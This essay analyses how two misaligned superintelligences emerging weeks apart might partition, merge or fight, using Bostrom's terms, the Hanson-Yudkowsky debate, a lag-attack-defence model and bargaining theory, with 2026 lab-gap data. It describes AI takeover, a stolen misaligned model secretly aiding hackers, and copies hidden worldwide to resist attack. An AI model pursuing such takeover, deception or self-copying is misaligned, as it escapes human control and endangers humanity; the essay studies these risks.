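# When two misaligned superintelligences emerge almost at once: division, merger or war

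## The scenario and its basic terms

Writers on AI risk usually describe a takeover by a single AI system. A laboratory builds a system that can do AI research as well as its staff. The system improves itself, or designs a better successor, until no human institution can stop it. After that, its goals determine what happens to the world. A less studied case involves two or more such systems. Different companies or governments build them, they pass human ability within weeks of each other, and none of them has goals that people would endorse. By the time the first can overpower humanity, the second is already strong enough to resist it.

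Such a standoff could end in partition, merger or war. In a partition, the systems stay separate and divide territory or resources. In a merger, they become one agent, or jointly build one, that serves a compromise between their goals (a "value handshake"). In a war, each tries to destroy or disable the other. Humans are not automatically a party to any of these outcomes, so their fate is a separate question, and a second superintelligence might make their prospects better or worse.

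### Terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The takeoff is the climb to that level, and Bostrom divides it into stages in the chapter *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*. It begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has the usual information sources and tools. Later the machine equals all of humanity combined, and the takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above that. The crossover is the point during the takeoff after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

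Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days (extended to weeks in his next chapter), moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. For the two-system case, a more useful range for "fast" is days to months, because in that range a lead of a few weeks might or might not decide the outcome.

A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers and humanity at large do not share. In 2008 the word for this was "unFriendly", and Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about its meaning in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson had used it for any competitor that comes to dominate all the others. Yudkowsky replied that it describes a system's values, and that a mind more powerful than every other could still be friendly. A misaligned system need not be malicious. The standard example is an AI that maximizes paperclips and takes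 the atoms in human bodies because it can use them. Two misaligned systems need not share goals, since one may maximize paperclips and the other something equally alien.

The term singleton is older than the 2014 book. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition is broad enough to include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that enough agents adopt and enforce on one another.

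A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other assets large enough for "complete world domination". Its holder could form a singleton, but could in principle choose not to. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if one extremely powerful AI shapes the future, and multipolar if several do so through cooperation or conflict.

### Why people expected one winner

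The simplest argument compares how long a takeoff lasts with how far behind the nearest competitor is. If a takeoff lasts a week and the competitor is a year behind, the first system finishes before the second one starts. To estimate realistic gaps, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the twentieth century. The runner-up trailed by about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellite launch, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Bostrom concluded that two projects are highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that either outcome is quite possible if the takeoff is moderate.

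Six hand-picked cases are weak evidence, and they don't all support the same conclusion. In three of them, the runner-up was four months or less behind the leader. That gap would give the leader ample time to complete a takeoff lasting hours, but if takeoff lasted six months, all three runners-up would have started before the leader finished.

Followers can also copy the leader, which slows the growth of its lead. Bostrom replies that copying works only when the follower is close behind. An AI would also probably leak less than a human organization, since it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. And the gap in capability can widen late in a takeoff. Suppose a takeoff takes a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before the next. Both are in takeoff together for half a year, yet the leader finishes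 three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would be enough for the leader to disable its competitors and form a singleton.

All of this depends on how fast AI advances. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very rapid change would produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. If change were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

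### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The longest argument about whether to expect one winner took place in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, between Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They disagreed mainly about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. According to Kaj Sotala's summary, included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's volume, Hanson puts this chance below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

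Yudkowsky's case for sudden growth starts from an AI's ability to rewrite its own code. Human brains improved science and technology but were not redesigned in turn. He compared the change to an investor who stops spending the interest on a bond and uses it to buy more bonds, so that wealth grows exponentially instead of linearly. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would either fizzle, because each improvement makes too few further ones possible, or explode. A gradual takeoff would require diminishing returns to set in at exactly the right rate, which seemed unlikely to him. A sudden gain in computing power could also set off rapid growth in a slow system. An AI that needs fifty years to carry out its planned improvements might take over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, every later improvement would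 then run on all the extra hardware.

Fast growth produces a single winner only if the growth stays in one place. Yudkowsky argued that it would, based on the state of AI in 2008. Projects used incompatible designs and could hardly trade what their programs had learned. Even two copies of the same program would store the idea of an apple differently if they learned it independently. Improvements would therefore stay with the system that made them and compound there. This part of the argument has aged badly, because today's leading models have much more in common in design and training data than the projects of 2008, and developers can train one model on the outputs of another. Yudkowsky did allow an exception for systems that share an architecture, and that exception now looks closer to the normal case.

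Hanson answered with economic history. Growth always involves many loops in which one improvement speeds another, and together they nearly always produce steady exponential growth. Hanson counted only three sudden, lasting jumps in the growth rate over the past few million years: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, the gains were more widely spread. Essentially everyone alive today descends from the first humans to have the key innovation. Where farming spread, invading farmers seem to have contributed only some 20 to 50% of the later population, because locals learned the techniques in time. Western Europe, which started the Industrial Revolution, increased its relative number of descendants by a factor of less than 2.5, although it gained more in wealth. Hanson attributed the wider spread largely to information leaking faster, and expected AI to follow the pattern, with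 many competitors who buy from and copy one another.

A trend drawn from three events is weak evidence, and Hanson called it a "useful, if weak" guide. Yudkowsky offered no quantitative model and said that none was possible. Hanson also argued, independently of growth rates, that people can turn any technology into a winner-take-all contest by expecting others to treat it as one. Yudkowsky granted this for technologies where sharing keeps everyone roughly level and hoarding lets one party pull ahead. He thought AI favored a single winner more strongly, because even if all parties shared everything, one would sooner or later make a discovery that gave it the option of taking over.

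### What a narrow lead changes

The two-system case combines the fast takeoff Yudkowsky described with the competing systems Hanson described, though with only a few competitors. Bostrom came close to describing it when he wrote that what matters is how many projects finish takeoff so close together that none has a decisive strategic advantage. In his own example, takeoff lasts one year and the leader is six months ahead. If the lead were three weeks instead, the follower would be about ten weeks past the crossover when the leader reached strong superintelligence, and would reach that level itself three weeks later. The leader's plan for disabling its competitors would have to work soon, and against a system that is already superhuman.

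A three-week lead can still be large. If both systems double in capability every week near the end, the leader is eight times as capable as the follower. If they double every day, it is about two million times as capable. Yudkowsky imagined a state whose software copies of human researchers were just one day ahead of anyone else's. With advanced nanotechnology already available, the copies might reach a hundred thousand times human speed within an hour and a million times an hour later. At that speed, they would do more than two thousand years of thinking in the rest of the day. So even a short lead may be decisive, depending on how long an attack and a defence take to prepare, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set out to model.

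When the lead is not decisive, time pressure is itself a danger. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes a "first strike" problem, in which anyone who realizes that a rival will soon be able to take over the world has a reason to destroy that rival first. A mistaken belief that a takeover is coming creates the same motive. Human governments with nuclear weapons face this problem too, so they may also have a motive to strike early.

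A narrow lead rules out the quick route to a singleton, conquest by the first system, but one could still form in other ways. Under Bostrom's broad definition, two rivals that merge form a singleton by agreement, and a partition with strong enough shared rules might count as one too. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form some kind of singleton. If he is right, a standoff between two systems may be temporary.

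Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several superintelligences are safer for humans than one. If one new system in ten is aligned, a single winner has a 10% chance of taking humanity's side, whereas about a tenth of a large population of systems would do so. This argument doesn't apply if every system is misaligned, but two of their other points still do. Weak parties can sometimes matter as members of a coalition, as small states do, and they can die as bystanders when strong parties fight.

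### Expected utility, Pareto inefficiency and credible promises

The analysis of what two such systems would do mostly treats them as maximizers of expected utility. Such an agent scores how good each possible result of an action would be, multiplies each score by the result's probability, adds these up, and picks the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky used invented numbers to explain why a lone unfriendly AI would not trade with humanity. Trade is worth 10 to it and the universe is worth 1,000. If a takeover might fail and leave it with nothing, it should try whenever the chance of success is above 1%. A rival superintelligence can offer much more than humans can. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would value half the universe at 500, so it would prefer to gamble on the whole only if its chance of winning were above 50%.

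An outcome is Pareto-inefficient if some available alternative would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In the cases that matter most here, the alternative is better for everyone. For example, if two heirs spend a third of an estate on lawyers and then split the rest equally, both end up with less than if they had split the whole estate equally at the start. Foresight Institute uses the term "pareto-preferred" for dealings that leave each party better off by its own standards. Recognizing that an outcome is inefficient doesn't explain how to avoid it, since the heirs may each have thought they would win.

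Or they may not have trusted each other. A promise is credible if the other side has good reason to think its maker will keep it, either because keeping it will still be in the maker's interest or because breaking it will be impossible. Suppose two AIs agree to share every research advance. Yudkowsky worried that one of them could later withdraw, keep following the other's open results while withholding its own, and take over once it was far enough ahead. A rival that expects this has little reason to sign. Yudkowsky also mentioned a possible remedy, a binding agreement made in advance and enforced by continuous monitoring or by inspection of source code. Unlike a human negotiator, a program could perhaps reveal its intentions by handing over a readable copy of itself, provided the other side can check that the copy is the program actually running.

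## When a lead of weeks leaves two systems standing

Two systems remain unless the leader can disable its rival before the rival has a working defence. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, presents a simple model of this race. It seems to have stayed a draft, since Kirk-Giannini's Center for AI Safety profile lists a journal for the pair's other joint paper but none for this one.

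### The lag-attack-defence model

The model uses four lengths of time. Takeoff time runs from when a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can prepare an attack or a defence. Takeoff in this sense can end before the system is superintelligent. Lag time is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the laggard's. Attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack. Defence time is how long it needs to plan and set up a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place.

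Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list eight assumptions:

- The leader either attacks or pursues other goals, and the laggard either defends or pursues other goals.
- The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the laggard defends as soon as it can.
- Both know which of them started first.
- There are only two systems.
- An attack succeeds if the target has not completed its defence, and fails if it has.
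- There is only one round of action.
- Each system decides without knowing what the other has decided.
- The two cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Now count the days from the start of the leader's takeoff. The leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The laggard starts later, so its defence is ready after the lag time plus its takeoff time plus its defence time. The leader wins if

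takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

attack < lag + defence.

The second system survives only if the leader's lead is shorter than the time needed to prepare an attack minus the time needed to prepare a defence. With a three-week lead, an attack must take more than three weeks longer to prepare than a defence. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the leader wins however small its lead is.

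Takeoff time does not affect the outcome in the model, even though much of the debate is about takeoff speed, because a longer takeoff delays the leader's attack and the laggard's defence by the same amount. Bostrom's point that the gap can widen late in a takeoff does not change the result either, since in the model an attack's success depends only on timing, however much stronger the attacker is.

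The cancellation only works if both takeoffs last equally long. If the laggard copies some of the leader's methods and completes takeoff ten days faster, its effective lag is ten days shorter. Takeoff can also affect the result indirectly, because a system that is already superintelligent when it gets free should need less time to prepare an attack or a defence.

### Working the numbers

Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader strikes 100 days after the end of its takeoff. The laggard's defence would have been ready on day 101, so the leader wins. Now suppose that resources are scarcer, so the attack takes 150 days and the defence takes 75, while the lag is still 51. The defence is ready on day 126, the attack comes on day 150, and both systems survive.

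Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this example to argue for limiting the resources that AI systems can reach. A much smaller change would have been enough, since the laggard survives if both jobs take just over 2% longer. If both systems are twice as fast instead, the attack takes 50 days and the defence 25, and the leader wins by 26 days. A given lag therefore becomes more decisive when superhuman planning shortens both attack and defence.

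Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to work with probabilities. The three durations can be ordered from longest to shortest in six ways. In four of them, the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, so the leader is bound to win. In the other two, the attack time is the longest, and the result depends on the exact lengths. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein fill in the probabilities for someone who expects a lag of months, and attack and defence times of days.

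| Order, longest first | Does the leader win? | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | Yes | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | Yes | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | Yes | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | Yes | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defence | Depends | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Depends | 0.04 |

The four certain cases add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound on the chance of a single winner. But 0.90 of that comes from the two rows with the longest of the three lags. Someone who expects a lag of two or three weeks would have to move much of that probability elsewhere, which could make the bound far lower.

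A second method gives each duration a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Lag plus defence minus attack is then also normally distributed, and the chance of a single winner is the chance that this total is above zero. In one example, the lag averages 60, the attack 6 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. The total averages 57 with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so a single winner is practically certain. In the other, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The total averages −12 with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the chance of a single winner is about 0.003.

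If the unit is days, that second example describes a two-week lead. It makes a standoff look almost inevitable, mainly because the spreads are so narrow. If the standard deviation of the attack time is 15 days instead of 3, which is still narrow given how little anyone knows about such attacks, the chance of a single winner rises to about 22%.

### When each system can choose

A leader that could win might still decide not to attack. In a more elaborate version of the model, both systems maximize expected utility. Let p be the leader's own estimate of the chance that its attack would succeed, either because it is fast enough or because the laggard never builds a defence. The leader attacks if

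p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of a failed attack) > value of not attacking.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader and living alongside its rival is worth 50. If a failed attack would leave the leader with 40, it should attack whenever its chance of success is above about 17%. If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, that chance has to be above 50%. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than peace, any chance of success is enough.

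Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a failed attack to leave the leader only somewhat worse off than not attacking, because it would have wasted some effort and might lose trade or face retaliation. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. When the lead is narrow, failure may well usually carry such a penalty, because the target is another superintelligence that will soon be as strong as the attacker is now.

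The laggard's choice is easier. If it is attacked, it loses everything whether its defence fails or it has none. If defending has little downside, it is worth trying even when it will probably fail.

The laggard could also attack. Its earliest strike comes after the lag, its takeoff and its attack time, while a leader that chooses to defend is ready after its own takeoff and defence time. The strike therefore succeeds if the lag plus the attack time is shorter than the defence time. With a lag of 21 days and an attack time of 10, the leader's defence would have to take more than 31 days. But the leader could then have struck first, 10 days after its own takeoff, while the laggard was still in takeoff. More generally, whenever the laggard can beat a leader that is defending, the leader could have won by attacking. So it makes sense for the laggard to attack only if it is confident that the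 leader will hold back.

All this assumes that both systems know who is ahead. If they don't, each has to consider that it may be behind and that its rival may attack first. That makes attacking less attractive and defending more so. Such uncertainty is especially likely when the lead is small. Two companies that keep their best systems secret could easily be wrong about which of them started takeoff three weeks earlier. Extra rivals also favor defense, since an attacker has to beat all of them in time to end up alone.

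### From a lead in weeks to a lead in capability

The simple model leaves out how much stronger the leader is. If both systems double in capability every d weeks and the leader is L weeks ahead, the leader has had L/d more doublings and is 2^(L/d) times as capable. Capability has no natural unit, so we can measure it by the number of equally skilled AI researchers each side can run.

| Lead | Doubling every 26 weeks | Every 4 weeks | Every week | Every 3 days |
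|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.03 | 1.2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 weeks | 1.08 | 1.7 | 8 | 128 |
| 6 weeks | 1.17 | 2.8 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 12 weeks | 1.38 | 8 | 4,096 | about 268 million |

A three-week lead is barely noticeable in the left-hand column and probably overwhelming in the right-hand one. Economists turn such factors into odds with contest success functions, formulas that calculate each side's chance of winning from the resources each puts into the fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two for future work. In the first, the leader's chance depends only on the ratio of resources and equals C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m), where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that leader and laggard spend on the conflict and m sets how much an advantage counts. In the second, it depends on the difference, C₁ − C₂.

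In the ratio version with m = 1, suppose resources grow in step with capability. A three-week lead then gives the leader a 52% chance of winning if capability doubles every 26 weeks, 63% if it doubles every 4 weeks, 89% if every week and 99% if every 3 days. Takeoff speed therefore has a large effect here, although it cancelled out of the simple model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff matters when outcomes are not all-or-nothing.

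Growth can also stop. Suppose both systems double in capability every week, the leader is three weeks ahead, and both eventually hit the same ceiling, perhaps set by the supply of chips. When the leader reaches the ceiling, it is eight times as capable as the laggard. That falls to four times after one week and twice after two, and after three weeks the systems are equal. If growth instead slows to one doubling every four weeks, the leader remains 1.7 times as capable as the laggard once both have passed the point where growth slows.

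A rival can close the gap overnight by stealing the leader's weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. In the scenario in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American companies trail the leading one by a month, and the top Chinese company trails by more than six. Chinese hackers steal one of the leader's models and later a far stronger one, which is misaligned and secretly helps them because it wants computing power and an ally. The Chinese system soon overtakes everything the United States has running, partly because the American government has ordered the original copies of the stolen model to shut down. A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, so theft alone does not make the two sides equal. Theft can also remove the rivalry, since two copies of one model may share the same goals. In the scenario, the stolen model and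 the Chinese company's own system join forces.

How a gap of months between developers today would change during a takeoff depends on how the laggard keeps up. Suppose one developer is 13 weeks behind another and capability doubles every 26 weeks, so the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. Then takeoff begins, and capability doubles every 2 weeks. If the laggard has to repeat every step on its own, the gap stays at 13 weeks and the leader becomes about 90 times as capable. If copying, leaks and hired staff keep the ratio at 1.4, the gap shrinks to one week. A standoff is much easier to imagine in the second case.

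### Gaps between developers in late 2026

The lead changes often among the top American AI companies. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for about a year from March 2023, and the second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the top spot changed 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These stays only roughly indicate the lag between companies, because a company can replace its own model at the top and the runner-up may have been close behind the whole time.

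Other measures also show a close race. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI all scored between 1,481 and 1,503. On the standard scale for such ratings, a 22-point gap means that voters would prefer the highest-rated company's answer to the lowest-rated one's about 53% of the time. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reported in *美国大模型为何再度领先* that the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 65, 62 and 62 in December on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

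Chinese developers are further behind, though estimates of the gap vary. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025 their models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. Two months later, 祁's figures had the best Chinese model at 47 points against 65, or 28% lower. Much of the discrepancy arose because Artificial Analysis switched in late October to harder tests, with more software engineering and scientific research. A Chinese model that had ranked fourth in the world under the old tests dropped sharply. 祁 thinks the new tests exposed a weakness that the old ones had missed. If so, the larger gap matters more here, because a takeoff depends on AI that can do research. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions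 are under threat*, warned that the lag could reach nine months as the United States restricts chips and tries to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs.

All these comparisons use released models. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared models with downloadable weights to models whose weights companies keep private. They note that their four-month figure is probably too low whenever a leading laboratory has a better model it hasn't released. Comparisons between the leading laboratories have the same problem, since any of them may have an unreleased model that is months ahead of its public one.

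On these figures, two nearly simultaneous systems would most likely come from two American companies. An American and a Chinese system would emerge almost together only through theft, or through copying that shrinks the lag as takeoff speeds up. More projects also leave smaller gaps between neighboring competitors. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American companies at the frontier with dozens of strong Chinese developers. However, competitors are most tightly clustered some way behind the frontier, and the two-system case depends on the gap between first and second place.

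### How fast takeoff might be

AI progress has been speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to a greater focus on reinforcement learning. More recently, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluator METR analyzed OpenAI's data on how well its models predict unseen text. Their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

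If capability sped up by the same factor, its doubling time would drop from 26 weeks to just under 4, and a three-week lead would mean a capability advantage of about 1.75 times instead of 1.08. But prediction error is not the same as capability, and the data come from one company's models tested on its own code. The acceleration makes a takeoff lasting months more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence for one lasting days.

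Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, doubts that self-improvement will produce a single winner, because each gain in intelligence brings a less than proportional gain in results, hardware takes time to build, and the leading competitors are close together. On this view, several systems would share power for a long time. The first two points are reasons to expect long doubling times, as in the left-hand columns of the table above. The third is accurate today, but a small gap in calendar time protects the laggard only while growth stays fairly slow.

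The AI Futures Project still considers a fast takeoff highly plausible, and thinks its scenario would play out much the same way in 2030 or 2035. Both sides have indirect evidence at best, because no system has yet improved itself from human level to far beyond it. The largest unknown in the calculation is whether the doubling time would fall to weeks or stay at months.

### Cyber attack and cyber defence

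Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use computer security to estimate attack and defence times. They take from a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe the idea that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but that this can reverse when both invest a great deal. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find. If each side finds one, there is a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker will use. If the defender finds and fixes all 100, the attacker has nothing to use. Superintelligent rivals would presumably both invest heavily, but a laggard in its first days of freedom might not have done so yet.

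Current AI systems have become strong at both cyberattack and cyberdefence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's latest models had taken over a hardened simulated company network unaided, though the network had no active defenders. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own, and the company let selected partners use it to find and fix bugs before the public release. In June 2026, 21 organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, later linked to Epoch data showing no rise in cyber incidents since the release of the stronger Claude Fable 5.

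The June disclosures resemble the head start for defenders that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend, which shortens defence time. But disabling a superintelligence for good is a very different task from breaking into a network. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the misaligned model hides copies of itself in cryptocurrency-mining farms and small data centres around the world. An attacker would have to find every copy. This requirement makes attacks much slower without slowing defence, so it helps the laggard. It also weakens the analogy with computer security, where one undetected flaw can be enough for the attacker to succeed.

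### Waiting and bargaining

The leader might also wait instead of attacking at the first opportunity. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, compared a future AI to the Go program AlphaGo, which maximized its probability of winning, not how quickly it won. Such a leader would wait as long as waiting improved its odds. If the odds depend on the ratio of the two systems' strengths and both double at the same steady rate, the ratio stays constant and waiting gains nothing. If doubling keeps getting faster, the ratio grows and waiting helps the leader. If growth slows toward a plateau, the ratio shrinks and waiting helps the laggard.

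Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case against bargaining depends partly on how the odds of victory change over time. They argue that the laggard has no reason to make concessions, since the leader could accept them and still gain by attacking later. They add that if capability grows at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning will stay the same or rise. This is true if the odds depend on the difference in strength, but it can fail if they depend on the ratio. Suppose both systems start from zero and gain one unit of strength a day, and the leader is 21 days ahead. On day 42 the leader has 42 units to the laggard's 21, and with m = 1 its chance of winning is 67%. On day 210 it has 210 units to 189, and its chance has fallen to 53%.

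Ruling out bargaining makes little difference in the simplest version of the model. If an attack is sure to succeed and does the leader no harm, the laggard has little to offer, and if it is sure to fail, the leader has no reason to try. The assumption matters when the outcome is uncertain and fighting does damage, as tends to happen when the lead is narrow. To defend it, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties may fight when they hide what they know or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. They think both conditions apply unless developers build AI systems to be honest and keep their promises, although they allow that a leader might honor a deal if it gained enough from trade. Their draft does not discuss the remedy Yudkowsky mentioned, a binding agreement enforced by inspecting source code.

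Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model of war to conflict between AI systems and people. It concludes that bargaining is especially likely to break down in such conflicts, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot see how AI systems reach their decisions, and the two sides analyze information differently. The last problem should be smaller between two AI systems with similar designs and training data. The other two could remain, since each system would have good reason to keep its rival from inspecting it.

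## Why fighting is usually worse than a deal for both sides

If two rival superintelligences agree on the odds of a war between them, at most one can have a better than even chance of winning. The stronger one can ask for more than half of the universe, and the weaker one has good reason to agree, since fighting would probably leave it with nothing. Political scientists have studied the same problem between states, and the standard model comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

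Fearon asks why wars happen when both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting. Both would do better to agree in advance on whatever settlement the war would produce, even the side that would come out ahead. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides couldn't find, or couldn't trust, a deal that was better for both, and not just that each expected to gain from fighting.

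### The bargaining range

Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they make a deal, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, both measured as shares of the prize. If each side values resources in proportion to their amount, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

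A prefers a deal to war if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which is the same as x being less than p + b. Both therefore prefer any division with

p − a < x < p + b.

This is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war.

Suppose A would win a war with probability p = 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 of the total value at stake by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A accepts any share above 0.5 and B accepts any share above 0.3, so both prefer a deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. A 60–40 split, for instance, gives each side 0.1 more than it could expect from fighting.

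The range depends on what each side could win by fighting, not on what it holds now. If A controls only 40% of the prize, it gains by going to war unless B offers it at least 50%. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that B should then concede enough to prevent war, however much that is. Suppose A is almost certain to win (p = 0.95) and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. War is then worth 0.855 to A and 0.045 to B. If B offers A just enough to prevent war, B keeps 0.145, more than three times what it could expect from fighting, because it gets the tenth that war would have destroyed.

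So a laggard can have a strong reason to make concessions even when it is very weak. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that it has none, but their argument holds only if the leader would take the concessions and attack anyway.

### The assumptions

Fearon's proof that a bargaining range exists needs three assumptions:

- The sides can divide the prize in any proportion.
- There is a true probability that A would win, and both sides know that there is one.
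- Neither side likes risk for its own sake.

To settle on a deal within the range, the sides must also roughly agree on that probability and trust each other to keep the deal.

It is fairly safe to assume that superintelligences competing for resources could split them, because matter, energy and computing power can be divided very finely. It is less safe to assume that they would agree on the odds of winning. Fearon argues that rational rivals with different estimates still know that there is only one true probability, and therefore that some deal must be better than war. But they may not know which deal. If two sides are each certain of winning $100 in a war that would cost them $20 apiece, each will hold out for $80. Goldstein points out that a first war between AI and humanity would have no track record to learn from and would involve new kinds of weapons, and the same is true of a first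 war between superintelligences.

Fearon thinks it is safe to assume that states dislike risk, because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. He compares risk-loving leaders to compulsive gamblers and suggests Hitler as a possible example. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI systems, whose attitude to risk depends on how their training turned out. It is also doubtful that both sides would keep a deal, since no court or police force has authority over two superintelligences, although they may be able to bind themselves in ways that states cannot.

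The model also assumes that keeping the peace uses up none of the prize. Powell notes that states may have to keep paying for forces to deter each other, and may prefer to fight if this costs more in the long run than a war. With p = 0.6 and war costs of 0.1 each, the two sides can expect a combined 0.8 of the prize from fighting. If guarding against each other would use up more than 0.2 of the prize, no peaceful division would give both sides as much as they expect from war.

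### What war costs an agent with very large aims

Because a and b are shares of the prize, they depend on what is at stake. Fearon notes that if two states have little to gain from beating each other, a and b are large even if a war would do little damage. A superintelligence that wants the whole reachable universe has so much to gain that even a very destructive war could take only a tiny share of the prize. Suppose a war ruined the solar system but the winner could still expand beyond it. Our galaxy alone has at least 100 billion stars, so the damage would be about one part in 100 billion of the galaxy, and far less of the universe. With p = 0.6, the bargaining range would run from just under 0.6 to just over it.

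When fighting would do little damage, a deal still exists in theory, but a slight disagreement about the odds is enough to rule it out. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts A's chance at 0.59, A demands a share of almost 0.6 and B offers barely more than 0.59. If the damage from fighting would instead set each side back by 0.1, the same disagreement would only narrow the range of acceptable deals from 0.2 to 0.19.

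Physical damage therefore gives such agents little reason to keep the peace. The risk that neither gets the prize matters much more. Suppose a war has a 0.2 chance of destroying both systems, and ignore all other losses. If they aren't both destroyed, A wins with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A's overall chance of winning is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and B's is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A prefers any share of the prize above 0.48 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.32, so a deal is better for both if A's share is between 0.48 and 0.68. The width of that range, 0.2, equals the chance that war destroys both.

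For agents that value resources in proportion to their quantity, a one-in-five chance of losing everything is as bad as losing a fifth for certain. Powell's formulas for a war that destroys a fraction d of the prize, p(1 − d) for A and (1 − p)(1 − d) for B, therefore give the same numbers. Goldstein uses these formulas and describes the range as running between the two expressions. But the second is B's minimum share, so A's share can go up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

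The stronger side loses more from mutual ruin because it had the better chance of winning. This gives a weak laggard bargaining power if it could destroy the leader along with itself. Suppose A's chance of winning a war that doesn't ruin both sides is p = 0.95, and the chance of mutual ruin is 0.2. Both sides then prefer a deal to war if A's share is between 0.76 and 0.96. B could get as much as 24% of the universe, although it has only a 4% chance of winning a war. Goldstein expects the losses from conflict to shrink as the gap in power grows. If the chance of mutual ruin shrinks too, the laggard loses most of this bargaining power.

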